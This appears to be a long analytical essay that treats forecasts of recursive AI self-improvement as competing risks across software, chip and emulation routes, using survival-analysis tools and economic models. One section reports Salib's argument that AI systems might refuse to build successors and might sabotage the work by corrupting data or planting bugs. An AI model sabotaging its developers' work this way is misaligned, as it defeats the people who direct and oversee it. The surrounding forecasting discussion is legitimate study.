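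A median date of 2073 is therefore a poor guide to emulation's cause-specific hazard. Given the technical obstacles, this hazard is probably close to zero for at least the next decade. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides emulation into two problems, scanning a brain and working out the rules its neurons follow. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion connections. Scanning a whole brain with today's electron microscopes would take roughly 190,000 years of microscope time and cost about $100 billion. A better optical method might cut this to about 16,000 years and $4 billion.

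The rules may be harder, especially those for how connections change as a brain learns. Scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a small worm, *C. elegans*, for nearly four decades and still can't emulate the whole animal faithfully. The essay quotes Max Schons's estimate of the late 2040s for a first human emulation, with an error of 20 to 50 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is optimistic about the technology but also predicts a wait of decades.

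Even if emulation were the first route to reach human-level intelligence, it might not set off an acceleration. According to the essay, one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at most about five times as fast as a person. A company that wanted more AI research could hire people for far less. Emulations would have to become much cheaper before they could take over the work of improving themselves, which gives the other routes still more time to arrive first.

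### Routes that nobody has named

A forecaster can roughly estimate the hazard of an unknown route from how often the field has changed direction. Suppose a forecaster counts three changes in the dominant method of AI research over 70 years, or about 0.04 a year. If half of such changes come from ideas nobody had listed, and a fifth of those would set off an acceleration, the hazard is about 0.004 a year. The field is much larger now than it was for most of that time, and AI now does some of the searching for new methods. If that makes changes five times as frequent, the hazard is about 0.02 a year. These inputs are guesses, and the result could easily be wrong by more than a factor of five, but it is much more plausible than an estimate of zero.

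Leaving out unknown routes means setting their hazard to zero. In the earlier example, the hazards were 0.10 a year for route A, 0.03 for B and 0.02 for C. Suppose half of C's hazard comes from unnamed routes. The table shows the ten-year probabilities with that half included and with it left out in two different ways.

| | Unnamed routes included | Left out | Left out, with the chance of any arrival kept at 78% |
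|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Route B | 16% | 16% | 17% |
| Route C, named | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Route C, unnamed | 5% | | |
| No arrival | 22% | 25% | 22% |

If the forecaster drops the unnamed hazard, a little under half of its 5% goes to "no arrival" and the rest to the named routes. Over a longer horizon, the named routes would get nearly all of it, because some route would almost certainly have arrived. The error is also larger when a forecaster takes the overall chance of an arrival from another source, such as a survey, and divides it among the named routes, which then get the whole 5%, as in the last column.

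Unnamed routes also become relatively more important if no route arrives for some time. In an earlier example, five years without an arrival reduced route A's average hazard from 0.11 to 0.07. If the hazard for unnamed routes is equally likely to be 0.004 or 0.02, the same wait reduces its average only from 0.0120 to 0.0117.

When someone describes a new route in detail, the forecaster should first take its hazard from the share set aside for unnamed routes. The total hazard should rise only if the new idea makes arrival more likely than the forecaster had already assumed.

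## The case that no loop sustains itself soon

Most of the examples so far use a total hazard of about 0.15 a year, which would be far too high if something slowed every loop. Even Anthropic, which expects a great deal from automated research, calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable". Some reasons for doubt would only delay a route's arrival, while others would rule the route out for good, so a forecast has to treat them differently.

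### Ideas that get harder to find

In 2020, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues reported that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found that steady progress in agriculture and other industries also took ever more research effort. If AI research works the same way, automated researchers will speed it up for a while, but then discoveries will become scarce.

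The usual reply is that those industries relied on human researchers, and better chips or crops did not increase their number. In the software loop, better software means more automated researchers. Estimates of r, the returns to research, lie on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

Even a loop that starts strong can weaken. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares two effects of a small improvement in AI. The improvement makes later research more productive by an amount g, after losses in review and testing. It also uses up some of the easier discoveries, which makes research harder by an amount σ. The improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if g/σ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

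In Burtsev's reference case, σ = 2/(1 − x), where x is the distance already covered towards the limit of the current research paradigm. If g is 3 (an invented value), the ratio g/σ starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 when x reaches a third. The loop then stops amplifying, with two-thirds of the distance left. A new architecture could move the limit further away and restart the loop.

Two of Burtsev's other results are less favourable to sceptics. A loop just above the threshold is hard to tell from ordinary progress. If the ratio is 1.2 and each successor takes three months, a gain grows by at most 20% a cycle and takes almost a year to double. The lack of an obvious runaway is therefore weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold. Companies also learn from each other, so an assessment of one company could miss that two are above the threshold together. If each has a ratio of 0.8 by itself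 but also picks up 0.25 from its rival's improvements, the pair has a ratio of 1.05.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2020 study, makes a different argument, which amounts to Amdahl's law applied to an economy. He compares production to a chain in which the tasks that resist automation are weak links that hold back the whole.

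There may also be weak links inside the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it a hundred times cheaper reduces the total to $50.5 million. However much AI improves that process, efficiency never quite doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call temporary gains like this "growth spurts". A spurt can also end because a process has little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. An arrival requires three doublings, so a spurt that stopped short of one would not count.

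A METR experiment published in July 2026 shows what a spurt might look like. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People found improvements more slowly, at about $2,500 for each 1%, but their returns diminished much less. Cunningham and a colleague compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the lower branches but can't reach the higher ones.

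A later model may get further, though, and a task that AI can't do limits the whole process only until AI can do it. The argument therefore holds only if some task stays out of AI's reach. Models have been getting better at research judgement, which used to be the favourite candidate. According to Mowshowitz, METR also found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. Experiments are a better candidate, because a cleverer researcher still has to wait for the results.

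### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Erdil and Barnett had to rely on a figure from American manufacturing to argue that a shortage of experiments would stop the software loop. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the relationship between researchers and computing power directly, using data from four leading AI companies. They looked at how the mix of the two changed with their relative prices. If companies readily switch to whichever becomes cheaper, one can probably replace the other.

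In the basic version of the model, researchers and computing power could replace each other fairly easily, but in a version that allowed for experiments growing along with the largest AI models, they could not. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The difference matters greatly for a forecast because a million automated researchers could work around a chip shortage in the first case but would mostly have to wait for chips in the second.

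Whitfill and Anson Ho argued later in 2025 that the debate needs experiments. The most direct kind would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, although AI agents could replace some of the people. Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the experiments they wanted in September 2026. The NanoGPT study comes fairly close because it varied the spending on agents. But it combined the cost of running the agents with the cost of their experiments, so it can't show whether labour or computing power for experiments ran short.

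Limited computing power could also hold back the loop because some algorithms are useful only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If past progress relied on such techniques, some of it came from bigger training runs and would stop with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson accepts the point but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress over a few months, in which the scale of training hardly changes. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would also have more reason to look for methods that work at their own scale.

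In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders have usually overestimated their training compute.

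His figures also show how much models can improve after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

This is good evidence that progress doesn't need ever larger training runs, but much weaker evidence about how much computing power experiments need. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. By one estimate, only 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments.

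If experiments are the bottleneck, growth in the supply of chips has so far kept it from slowing AI progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that Anthropic and OpenAI could take a larger share of the world's AI computing power for a few years, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation. A forecaster who thinks experiments are the bottleneck should therefore lower route A's hazard from about 2030, unless AI generates enough revenue by then to pay for the chips.

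### An AI's reasons not to build a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib makes an unusual argument for delay. He starts from the standard case that advanced AI is dangerous to people because a very capable system may pursue goals its makers did not intend, and nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same problem.

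In one of Salib's examples, an AI rewarded for producing paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The first AI now has a stronger rival for the world's metal. Salib uses words such as "fear" metaphorically. He claims that capable, goal-directed systems would act as if they feared such successors.

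Salib's argument depends on the order in which AI acquires abilities. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling a much more capable system. He expects AI to acquire these abilities in the same order. An AI that could build a better successor would then know the risk but not how to remove it, so it would wait. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

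That condition is the weak point. In route A, a company decides to train the next model, and current models do much of the work when asked. Salib accepts that people might continue anyway, and his argument doesn't cover AI tools that have no model of their own goals. He suggests that AI systems could resist by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. Progress at Anthropic became faster as its models did more of the research, which is evidence against widespread resistance. But those models may not yet have the abilities his argument requires.

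If Salib is right, the effect would be largest on Route C, at least where a program decides whether to rewrite itself. Route B might be affected least, because he considers it relatively safe for an AI to move to faster hardware without retraining. His argument also suggests a delay more than a permanent barrier, since an AI that learned to control its successors would have no reason to wait.

### How strong the loop is now

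Most of these arguments are about whether one improvement leads to a large enough next one, which elasticities can measure. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a bakery hires 1% more bakers and makes 0.6% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.6. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so if 1% more bread brings in 0.5% more revenue, 1% more bakers bring in 0.3% more revenue.

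For the software loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities:

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

The first elasticity is r. The second measures how much more research a company gets done when its models become more capable, and the third measures how much more capable the models become when software becomes more efficient. If the product of all three is above 1, the loop accelerates without more people or chips. The earlier condition, r > 1, is based on the assumptions that AI does all the research and that the automated workforce grows in step with efficiency, so the last two elasticities multiply to 1.

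The calibration sets r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both appear to have roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop accelerates only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, a continuous rate of about 15% per point. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have passed this threshold only if it had made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

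The estimate of the actual gain is about 9% a point. Its baseline is February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, and when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's research staff said that AI had quadrupled their output, and a gain of about 9% a point compounds to fourfold over 16 points. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and the next doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

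Every input is uncertain. Later estimates, which cover more stages of training, put the growth in software efficiency at 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Outsiders may also miss some of this growth. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep ever larger groups of chips busy, and if they succeed, the share of capacity in use stays the same, so an outside observer records no progress. Kaplan remarks that outsiders overestimate training compute, and if so, more of the gain must have come from software than they think.

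Research effort is probably growing faster too, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The fourfold gain comes from a staff survey, and METR has repeatedly found such evidence unreliable. METR's own survey of technical workers gave gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Also, the staff survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.

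The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows sixfold a year, not threefold | 25% | 9% |
| AI has doubled staff output, not quadrupled it | 15% | 4% |
| Staff output has a weight of 0.55 in research, as in Tadepalli's model | 15% | 5% |
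| Output doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4 | 15% | 17% over the last 4 |

The last row shows the comparison's main weakness. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The loop could therefore have been too weak to sustain itself for most of that period and still be strong enough now. This makes the calibration better evidence that acceleration had not become self-sustaining than that it won't soon.

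METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that some of its acceleration isn't real. Anthropic was also adding chips and staff, so its pace could have doubled whether or not the loop sustains itself.

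AI researchers disagree about what would follow the automation of their work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, from coding assistants to AI that does research by itself, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Still, 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

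The study is more useful for its arguments than for estimating the odds. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also ended just before the acceleration that METR measured. A METR forecasting study from August 2025 also predates that acceleration. In it, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. Evidence since then has weakened the case against a large speed-up, but it has weakened the case against a self-sustaining one much less.

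### Worlds in which a route never arrives

Some cancer patients never relapse, however long their doctors follow them. Statisticians call their share of all patients the cure fraction. In a forecast about AI, a route's cure fraction is the share of possible worlds in which its hazard stays at zero forever. If that share is π and the hazard in the other worlds is h(t), the probability that the route has not arrived by time t, considered alone, is

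S(t) = π + (1 − π) × exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Over time, the second term shrinks towards zero and the probability levels off at π. With a low but constant hazard, the probability keeps rising towards 1. The table compares a route with a 50% cure fraction and a hazard of 0.20 a year in the other worlds with a route that has a hazard of 0.057 a year in every world.

| Chance of arrival, considered alone | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
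|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cure fraction | 32% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| Low constant hazard | 25% | 43% | 82% | 94% |

The ten-year figure alone doesn't distinguish the two routes. The first route's cure fraction makes an early arrival more likely and a late one much less likely. It also makes waiting more informative. Ten years without an arrival raise the probability that the first route will never arrive from 50% to 88%, but leave the second route's chance of arriving in the next ten years the same as it was at the start.

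Doctors can estimate a cure fraction when the survival curve of many patients flattens out. For AI, the estimate has to come from an argument about how the loop works. Forethought's even odds on the software loop suggest a cure fraction of about 50% for route A, but only if the loop's strength is fixed. If researchers might later find methods with higher returns, some of the worlds counted as cured have a low hazard instead of none. Shortages of computing power and tasks that resist automation usually justify a later start or a lower hazard, because people can build more chips and AI can learn more tasks.

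The probability that no route ever arrives is smaller than any one route's cure fraction, because it requires every route to fail. By Forethought's estimates, there is a 10% chance that software and both chip loops together are too weak to sustain themselves. Even then, an unnamed route with a small constant hazard would eventually arrive. A forecast that gives "never" a substantial probability therefore needs either a reason that applies to every route or a halt to AI development.

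### A lasting halt as a competing event

A lasting halt by law or agreement has its own hazard rate, as in the earlier example. Counting it in a cure fraction would be a mistake, because a halt can happen even when the loop is strong, and it can happen after a route has arrived.

The next table again uses hazards of 0.03 a year for route B and 0.02 for route C. Route A has a hazard of 0.10 in the first column. In the other two columns, its hazard is 0.20 in half of the possible worlds and zero in the rest, so its average hazard also starts at 0.10. The last column adds a halt with a hazard of 0.02 a year. All these values are illustrative.

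| Ten-year probability | Constant hazards | Cure fraction for A | Cure fraction and halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A first | 52% | 37% | 35% |
| Route B first | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Route C first | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Lasting halt first | | | 11% |
| None of these | 22% | 34% | 28% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Including the cure fraction lowers route A's probability by 15 percentage points, most of which move to "none of these". The halt has a probability of 11% but changes the routes' probabilities by much less, because more than half of that 11% comes from futures in which no route would have arrived within ten years anyway. A halt that responded to warning signs would have a larger effect. If governments had a 10% chance of stopping route A just before it arrived, route A's probability would fall from 37% to 33%.

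Most current proposals would produce a pause. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would not cross a limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The pause would become a lasting halt only if companies never reached a milestone and still kept to the limit.

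Slowing AI development has some support. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to a call by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to coordinate their pace. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. None of this amounts to a permanent ban. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split even on whether regulators should set "red lines", though almost all favoured more transparency.

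An agreement might also close some routes and leave others open. A limit on pretraining loss would do little to prevent gains from later training, which is why Kaplan wants to combine it with other measures. Many proposed agreements would rely on monitoring large groups of chips. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations is a problem for such plans, because developers might soon be able to train dangerous models on chips that nobody monitors. Under a partial ban, the forecaster would have to lower the hazards of the banned routes and keep the other routes in the forecast. Route C's hazard might even need to rise, since companies would have a new reason to look for methods that need few chips.

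## Whether the first route pre-empts the others

Pre-emption is the assumption that once one route has arrived, the timing of the others no longer matters or can no longer be observed. The competing-risks calculation doesn't depend on this assumption, but the usefulness of its result does. If software arrives first and uses up most of the possible progress before the next chip factory opens, a forecast of the first arrival covers nearly everything a planner needs. If software arrives first but slows down after a year, and the remaining progress comes from chips, the same forecast misses the arrival of the chip route, which may be the larger event.

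### Speed, resources and the room that is left

The case for pre-emption rests mainly on speed. Forethought considers it conceivable that AI progress could become 100 times as fast as it has been recently, with effective compute doubling about once a day. At that pace, software would use up its estimated trillionfold room for improvement in 40 days, while a chip factory started a month earlier would still be under construction. This is a theoretical limit, though. Regulation, or physical limits reached before progress speeds up that much, could keep the pace well below it.

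Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement would also widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a company three months behind has a little over half as much as the leader. If progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed at three months, the leader would have about 300 times as much as that company. It could then probably outbid everyone else for chips and electricity.

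This argument concerns companies, however, and one company can pre-empt its rivals without the software route pre-empting the chip route. A company with a 300-fold lead would have good reason to set its automated researchers to work on chips, because better chips would also raise its effective compute. The lead itself may also be less decisive than it looks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a contest between AI companies in which the value of a head start can vary. At one extreme, the first to arrive wins almost every time. In intermediate cases, arriving first helps but doesn't settle who leads, perhaps because customers can switch to a later model.

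The case against pre-emption is that later loops still add to the gains from the first. Software keeps improving after the chip loops start, and each loop makes the others more productive. Forethought estimates that even if software reached its limits first, the two chip loops could still add about 11 orders of magnitude of effective compute using energy captured on Earth, almost as many as software's 12. If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have so far, software would produce about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and chips would produce another four to seven.

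Forethought's three scenarios differ in how these loops follow one another. In the gradual scenario, acceleration begins only when robots also build the factories. Route B therefore arrives first, although software research that AI may have taken over years earlier helps it.

In the bumpy scenario, a first acceleration in software runs down and chips then start a second, so the software route clearly doesn't pre-empt the chip route. Someone who stopped watching after the software route arrived would miss the period when chip-making countries gain influence, and most of the growth.

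Even in the rapid scenario, the best case for pre-emption, software brings the chip loops forward rather than pre-empting them. Software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, which improves technology so much that the delays in chip design and production shrink. The chip loops then take over before anyone notices a slowdown, so no one can find out when they would have been ready without the software gains.

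### Why the length of a round matters

How far software can improve before better chips start to contribute depends on software's generation time, the length of one round of the self-improvement loop. Many models of self-improvement leave out generation time and use the earlier equation dA/dt ∝ A^x, in which software efficiency (A) reaches infinity on a definite date if x is above 1.

The earlier table of doubling times shows how this happens. With returns to research of 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds about 3.4 months, however many doublings there are. If software behaved like this, every possible software improvement would happen within about 3.4 months, and no other route could have any effect in the meantime.

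Forethought's 2026 essay objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, while a real loop moves in steps. Suppose round n takes a time T_n, and no round can take less than a month. At most 12 rounds then fit into a year. Each round makes a finite improvement, so the total after a year is finite too, however large each improvement is. A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a limited time, which means that

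T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … must have a finite total

Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite.

The size of each improvement has surprisingly little effect on whether A reaches infinity on a definite date, as long as the improvements add up without limit. The essay compares two imaginary loops. The first multiplies A by 2^A in every round, but the length of its rounds shrinks only as 1/n, so A never reaches infinity on a definite date. The second adds only 1/n to A in round n, but its rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, so A does.

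Each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time. The essay's estimates range from seconds for an agent that rewrites its own harness, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. The loops that take seconds can't sustain rapid progress on their own, because they change only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

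A route can still arrive even if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Progress can accelerate when every round takes equally long, if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. If the percentage gain stays the same, progress accelerates only while the rounds are getting shorter. After that, growth is very fast but steady, and eventually it levels off. The essay describes this pattern as quite plausible.

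The table shows how the minimum could affect a contest between software and chips. It assumes, for illustration, that each round makes software 50% more efficient and that new chip factories take three years to build.

| Length of a software round | Rounds in three years | Software gain in three years | Time needed for a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 130-fold | 17 years |
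| 1 month | 36 | 2-million-fold | 5.7 years |
| 1 week | 156 | limit reached | 16 months |

If each round takes three months, about the current length, software has covered roughly two of its 12 orders of magnitude when the factories open, so chips have plenty of time to contribute. If each round takes a week, software covers all 12 before the factories open. The table probably makes pre-emption look too easy in one respect, because it assumes the factories still take three years even when software has improved a millionfold.

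### A model that continues after the first arrival

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a disease comes back. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 929 colon cancer patients. The cancer returned in 468 of them, and 452 died, 414 of these after a recurrence. A competing-risks analysis that stopped at each patient's first event would count only the 38 deaths that occurred without a recurrence.

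Statisticians call such data semi-competing risks. Xu, Kalbfleisch and Tai (2010), in *Statistical Analysis of Illness–Death Processes and Semicompeting Risks Data*, define the term by an asymmetry, in that death rules out a later recurrence but can still follow one. Patients whose cancer returns also tend to die sooner.

The standard tool is a multi-state model, which has a set of states and a rate for every permitted move between them. For example, a patient can move from "well" to "recurrence", from "well" to "dead", and from "recurrence" to "dead". Each rate is a hazard that applies only to patients in the state where the move begins. Competing risks are the special case in which every move goes directly from the starting state to a final one.

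Software and chips have much the same asymmetry. If software accelerates progress first, AI-improved chips can still cause a second acceleration later. But if chips come first, nobody can observe a later software-only arrival, because the chip supply is no longer fixed and we can't tell whether software would have accelerated without the new chips. A simple model therefore needs four states: "none", "software only", "software and chips", and "chips first".

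This example again uses illustrative hazards of 0.10 a year for the move from "none" to "software only" and 0.03 a year for the move from "none" to "chips first", and it leaves out route C. It adds the rate at which chips follow once software has arrived. The table gives the probability of each state after ten years for three values of that rate.

| State after ten years | Chips never follow (0) | Software has no effect on chips (0.03) | Software makes chips ten times as likely (0.30) |
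|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Software only | 56% | 47% | 13% |
| Software and chips | 0% | 9% | 43% |
| Chips first | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Software comes first with a probability of 56% in every column, and chips with a probability of 17%. The competing-risks forecast is the same in all three worlds. Yet the chance that chips are driving an acceleration by year 10, whether first or second, is 17%, 26% or 60%. (The 26% is the standalone probability of chips, as it should be when software neither helps nor hinders them.)

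Forethought's scenarios correspond to different rates in this model. In the bumpy scenario, the rate from "software only" to "software and chips" might be 0.2 a year, which gives an average wait of five years. In the rapid scenario, it might be 2 a year, which gives an average wait of six months. The probability that the world is in "software only" at year 10 would then be under 2%.

In a semi-Markov model, the rate can also depend on how long ago software arrived. If factories needed two years of refitting before chips could follow, and the rate was 0.30 per year from then on, the 43% in the last column would drop to 34%.

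Several important questions depend only on the first route to arrive, including when acceleration begins, which companies control it at the start, and whether the warning signs will appear in research departments or factories. A government that wants to act before acceleration begins can therefore use the competing-risks forecast alone.

Other questions need the full model, such as how long a software lead will last, when the owners of chip factories will gain bargaining power, and how much more capable AI will be ten years after the first arrival. A halt can also come after an arrival. Forecasting that would start from the first arrival and require another state in the model, with a rate leading to it from "software only".

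### When would chips have got there without software?

No list of states covers the question of when chips would have set off an acceleration without automated software research, if software in fact arrives first in 2031. A government considering a ban on such research would want to know, because the ban might delay an acceleration by twenty years or only two.

The question assumes that each route has its own arrival date, like the hidden dates of death described earlier. In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) proved that researchers can't determine how such dates are related by observing only the earliest one and its cause. His example was laboratory animals with several possible causes of death, and the result holds even if researchers know exactly how many died of each cause at each age.

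The proof is by construction. If the observed cause-specific hazard for each route is treated as the hazard of a separate timetable, independent of the others, then competition among these timetables reproduces the observed first arrivals exactly. An independent model therefore fits any such data, including data from a world in which the timetables are closely linked. A good fit is no evidence of independence, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

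Tsiatis also showed how large the error can be. In one of his examples, 37% of the animals would live to age 10 if only the first cause of death existed. A researcher whose only mistake was to assume that the causes of death were independent would calculate 14%.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which explanatory variables, such as a patient's age or treatment, let researchers recover the separate timetables. This requires many cases in which the variables differ, but AI has only one history.

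The remaining option is to state an assumption and vary it. *The versatility of multi-state models for the analysis of longitudinal data* (Farewell and Tom, 2012) describes a study of 10,308 British civil servants, some of whom stopped attending examinations. Nobody could know how many of those who stopped later had a non-fatal heart attack. The researchers represented the missing information with a single number, k, which relates the balance of fatal and non-fatal risks before people dropped out to the balance afterwards. They couldn't estimate k, so they published results for values of 0.5, 1 and 2. A forecaster could treat a ban on automated software research the same way, giving the date for the chip route under three assumptions: the ban leaves the hazard for chips unchanged, halves it by removing the AI that chip designers use, or doubles it by sending money and researchers to chips.

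### A driver that both routes share

The most likely link between the timetables is a shared cause. If AI systems keep getting more capable and investment keeps growing, both software and chips have better prospects, and a long slump would hurt both. Statisticians model this with a "frailty", a hidden multiplier on several hazards.

Suppose that route A has a hazard of 0.10 a year and route B a hazard of 0.03, and that conditions for AI are equally likely to be good or bad. Good conditions multiply both hazards by 1.8, and bad conditions multiply both by 0.2. The average multiplier is 1, so today's expected hazards are still 0.10 and 0.03.

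Without the shared driver, the probability of an arrival within ten years is 1 − exp(−1.3), or 73%. With it, the probability is 90% if conditions are good and 23% if they are bad, for an average of 57%. Uncertainty about conditions lowers the probability because good conditions can't raise an already high probability much, but bad conditions can lower it a lot. The chance that A comes first falls from 56% to 44% and the chance that B does falls from 17% to 13%, which leaves B's share of the arrivals unchanged.

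Time without an arrival also becomes evidence about both routes. The chance of getting through five years with no arrival is 31% in good conditions and 88% in bad ones. After five such years, the probability that conditions are good has dropped from 50% to 26%. The expected multiplier is then

0.26 × 1.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.62

This lowers B's expected hazard from 0.030 to about 0.019 without any new evidence specific to chips. In the earlier examples, where only A's hazard was uncertain, a long wait lowered only A's expected hazard, so B's share of the total rose. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much of the lack of success to attribute to software research and how much to conditions that affect everyone.

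An arrival is evidence that conditions are good. If three years pass without one, the expected hazard for chips (B) is 0.023. If software then arrives, the probability of good conditions rises to 83%, and the expected hazard for chips doubles to 0.046. Software does nothing to help chip research in this example, so chips arriving soon after software wouldn't prove that one loop had sped up the other. The model of Xu and colleagues has separate terms for the hidden multiplier and for the effect of the first event on the second, but telling them apart requires data on many patients.

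The example also illustrates Tsiatis's result numerically. With the shared driver, chips would have a 39% chance of arriving within 20 years if the software route didn't exist. A model that treats the routes as independent, but has the same probabilities for the first arrival at every date, gives 24%. A forecaster could defend either figure only with an argument about what drives the two routes.

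### When money follows the leading route

Hazards also depend on people's choices. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several firms competing for an invention that rewards only the first to make it. Each firm makes one payment at the start, and a larger payment gives it a higher hazard. The calculation is the same as for competing risks with constant hazards, except that the firms choose the hazards.

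In Loury's model, each firm spends less upfront as the number of rivals grows, because a rival reduces its chance of earning the money back. The invention still comes sooner, since the extra firms more than make up for this. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) added running costs, which end when any firm makes the invention. A rival then shortens the time for which a firm has to pay as well as reducing its chance of winning, and each firm spends more as competition grows. AI companies pay for most of a data centre in advance, but salaries and electricity are running costs, so the models don't settle whether a new competitor would make the others spend more.

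Neither model is about routes, but the same reasoning applies when investors divide money between software and chips. Suppose that an equal split produces the hazards used earlier, 0.10 for software and 0.03 for chips, and that a route needs four times as much money to double its hazard. If investors decide that software is ahead and give it 80% of the money, its hazard rises to 0.126 and the hazard for chips falls to 0.019. The chance that either route arrives within ten years rises only from 73% to 77%. But the investors' belief is partly self-fulfilling, because it raises software's chance of arriving first in that period from 56% to 67% and lowers that of chips from 17% to 10%.

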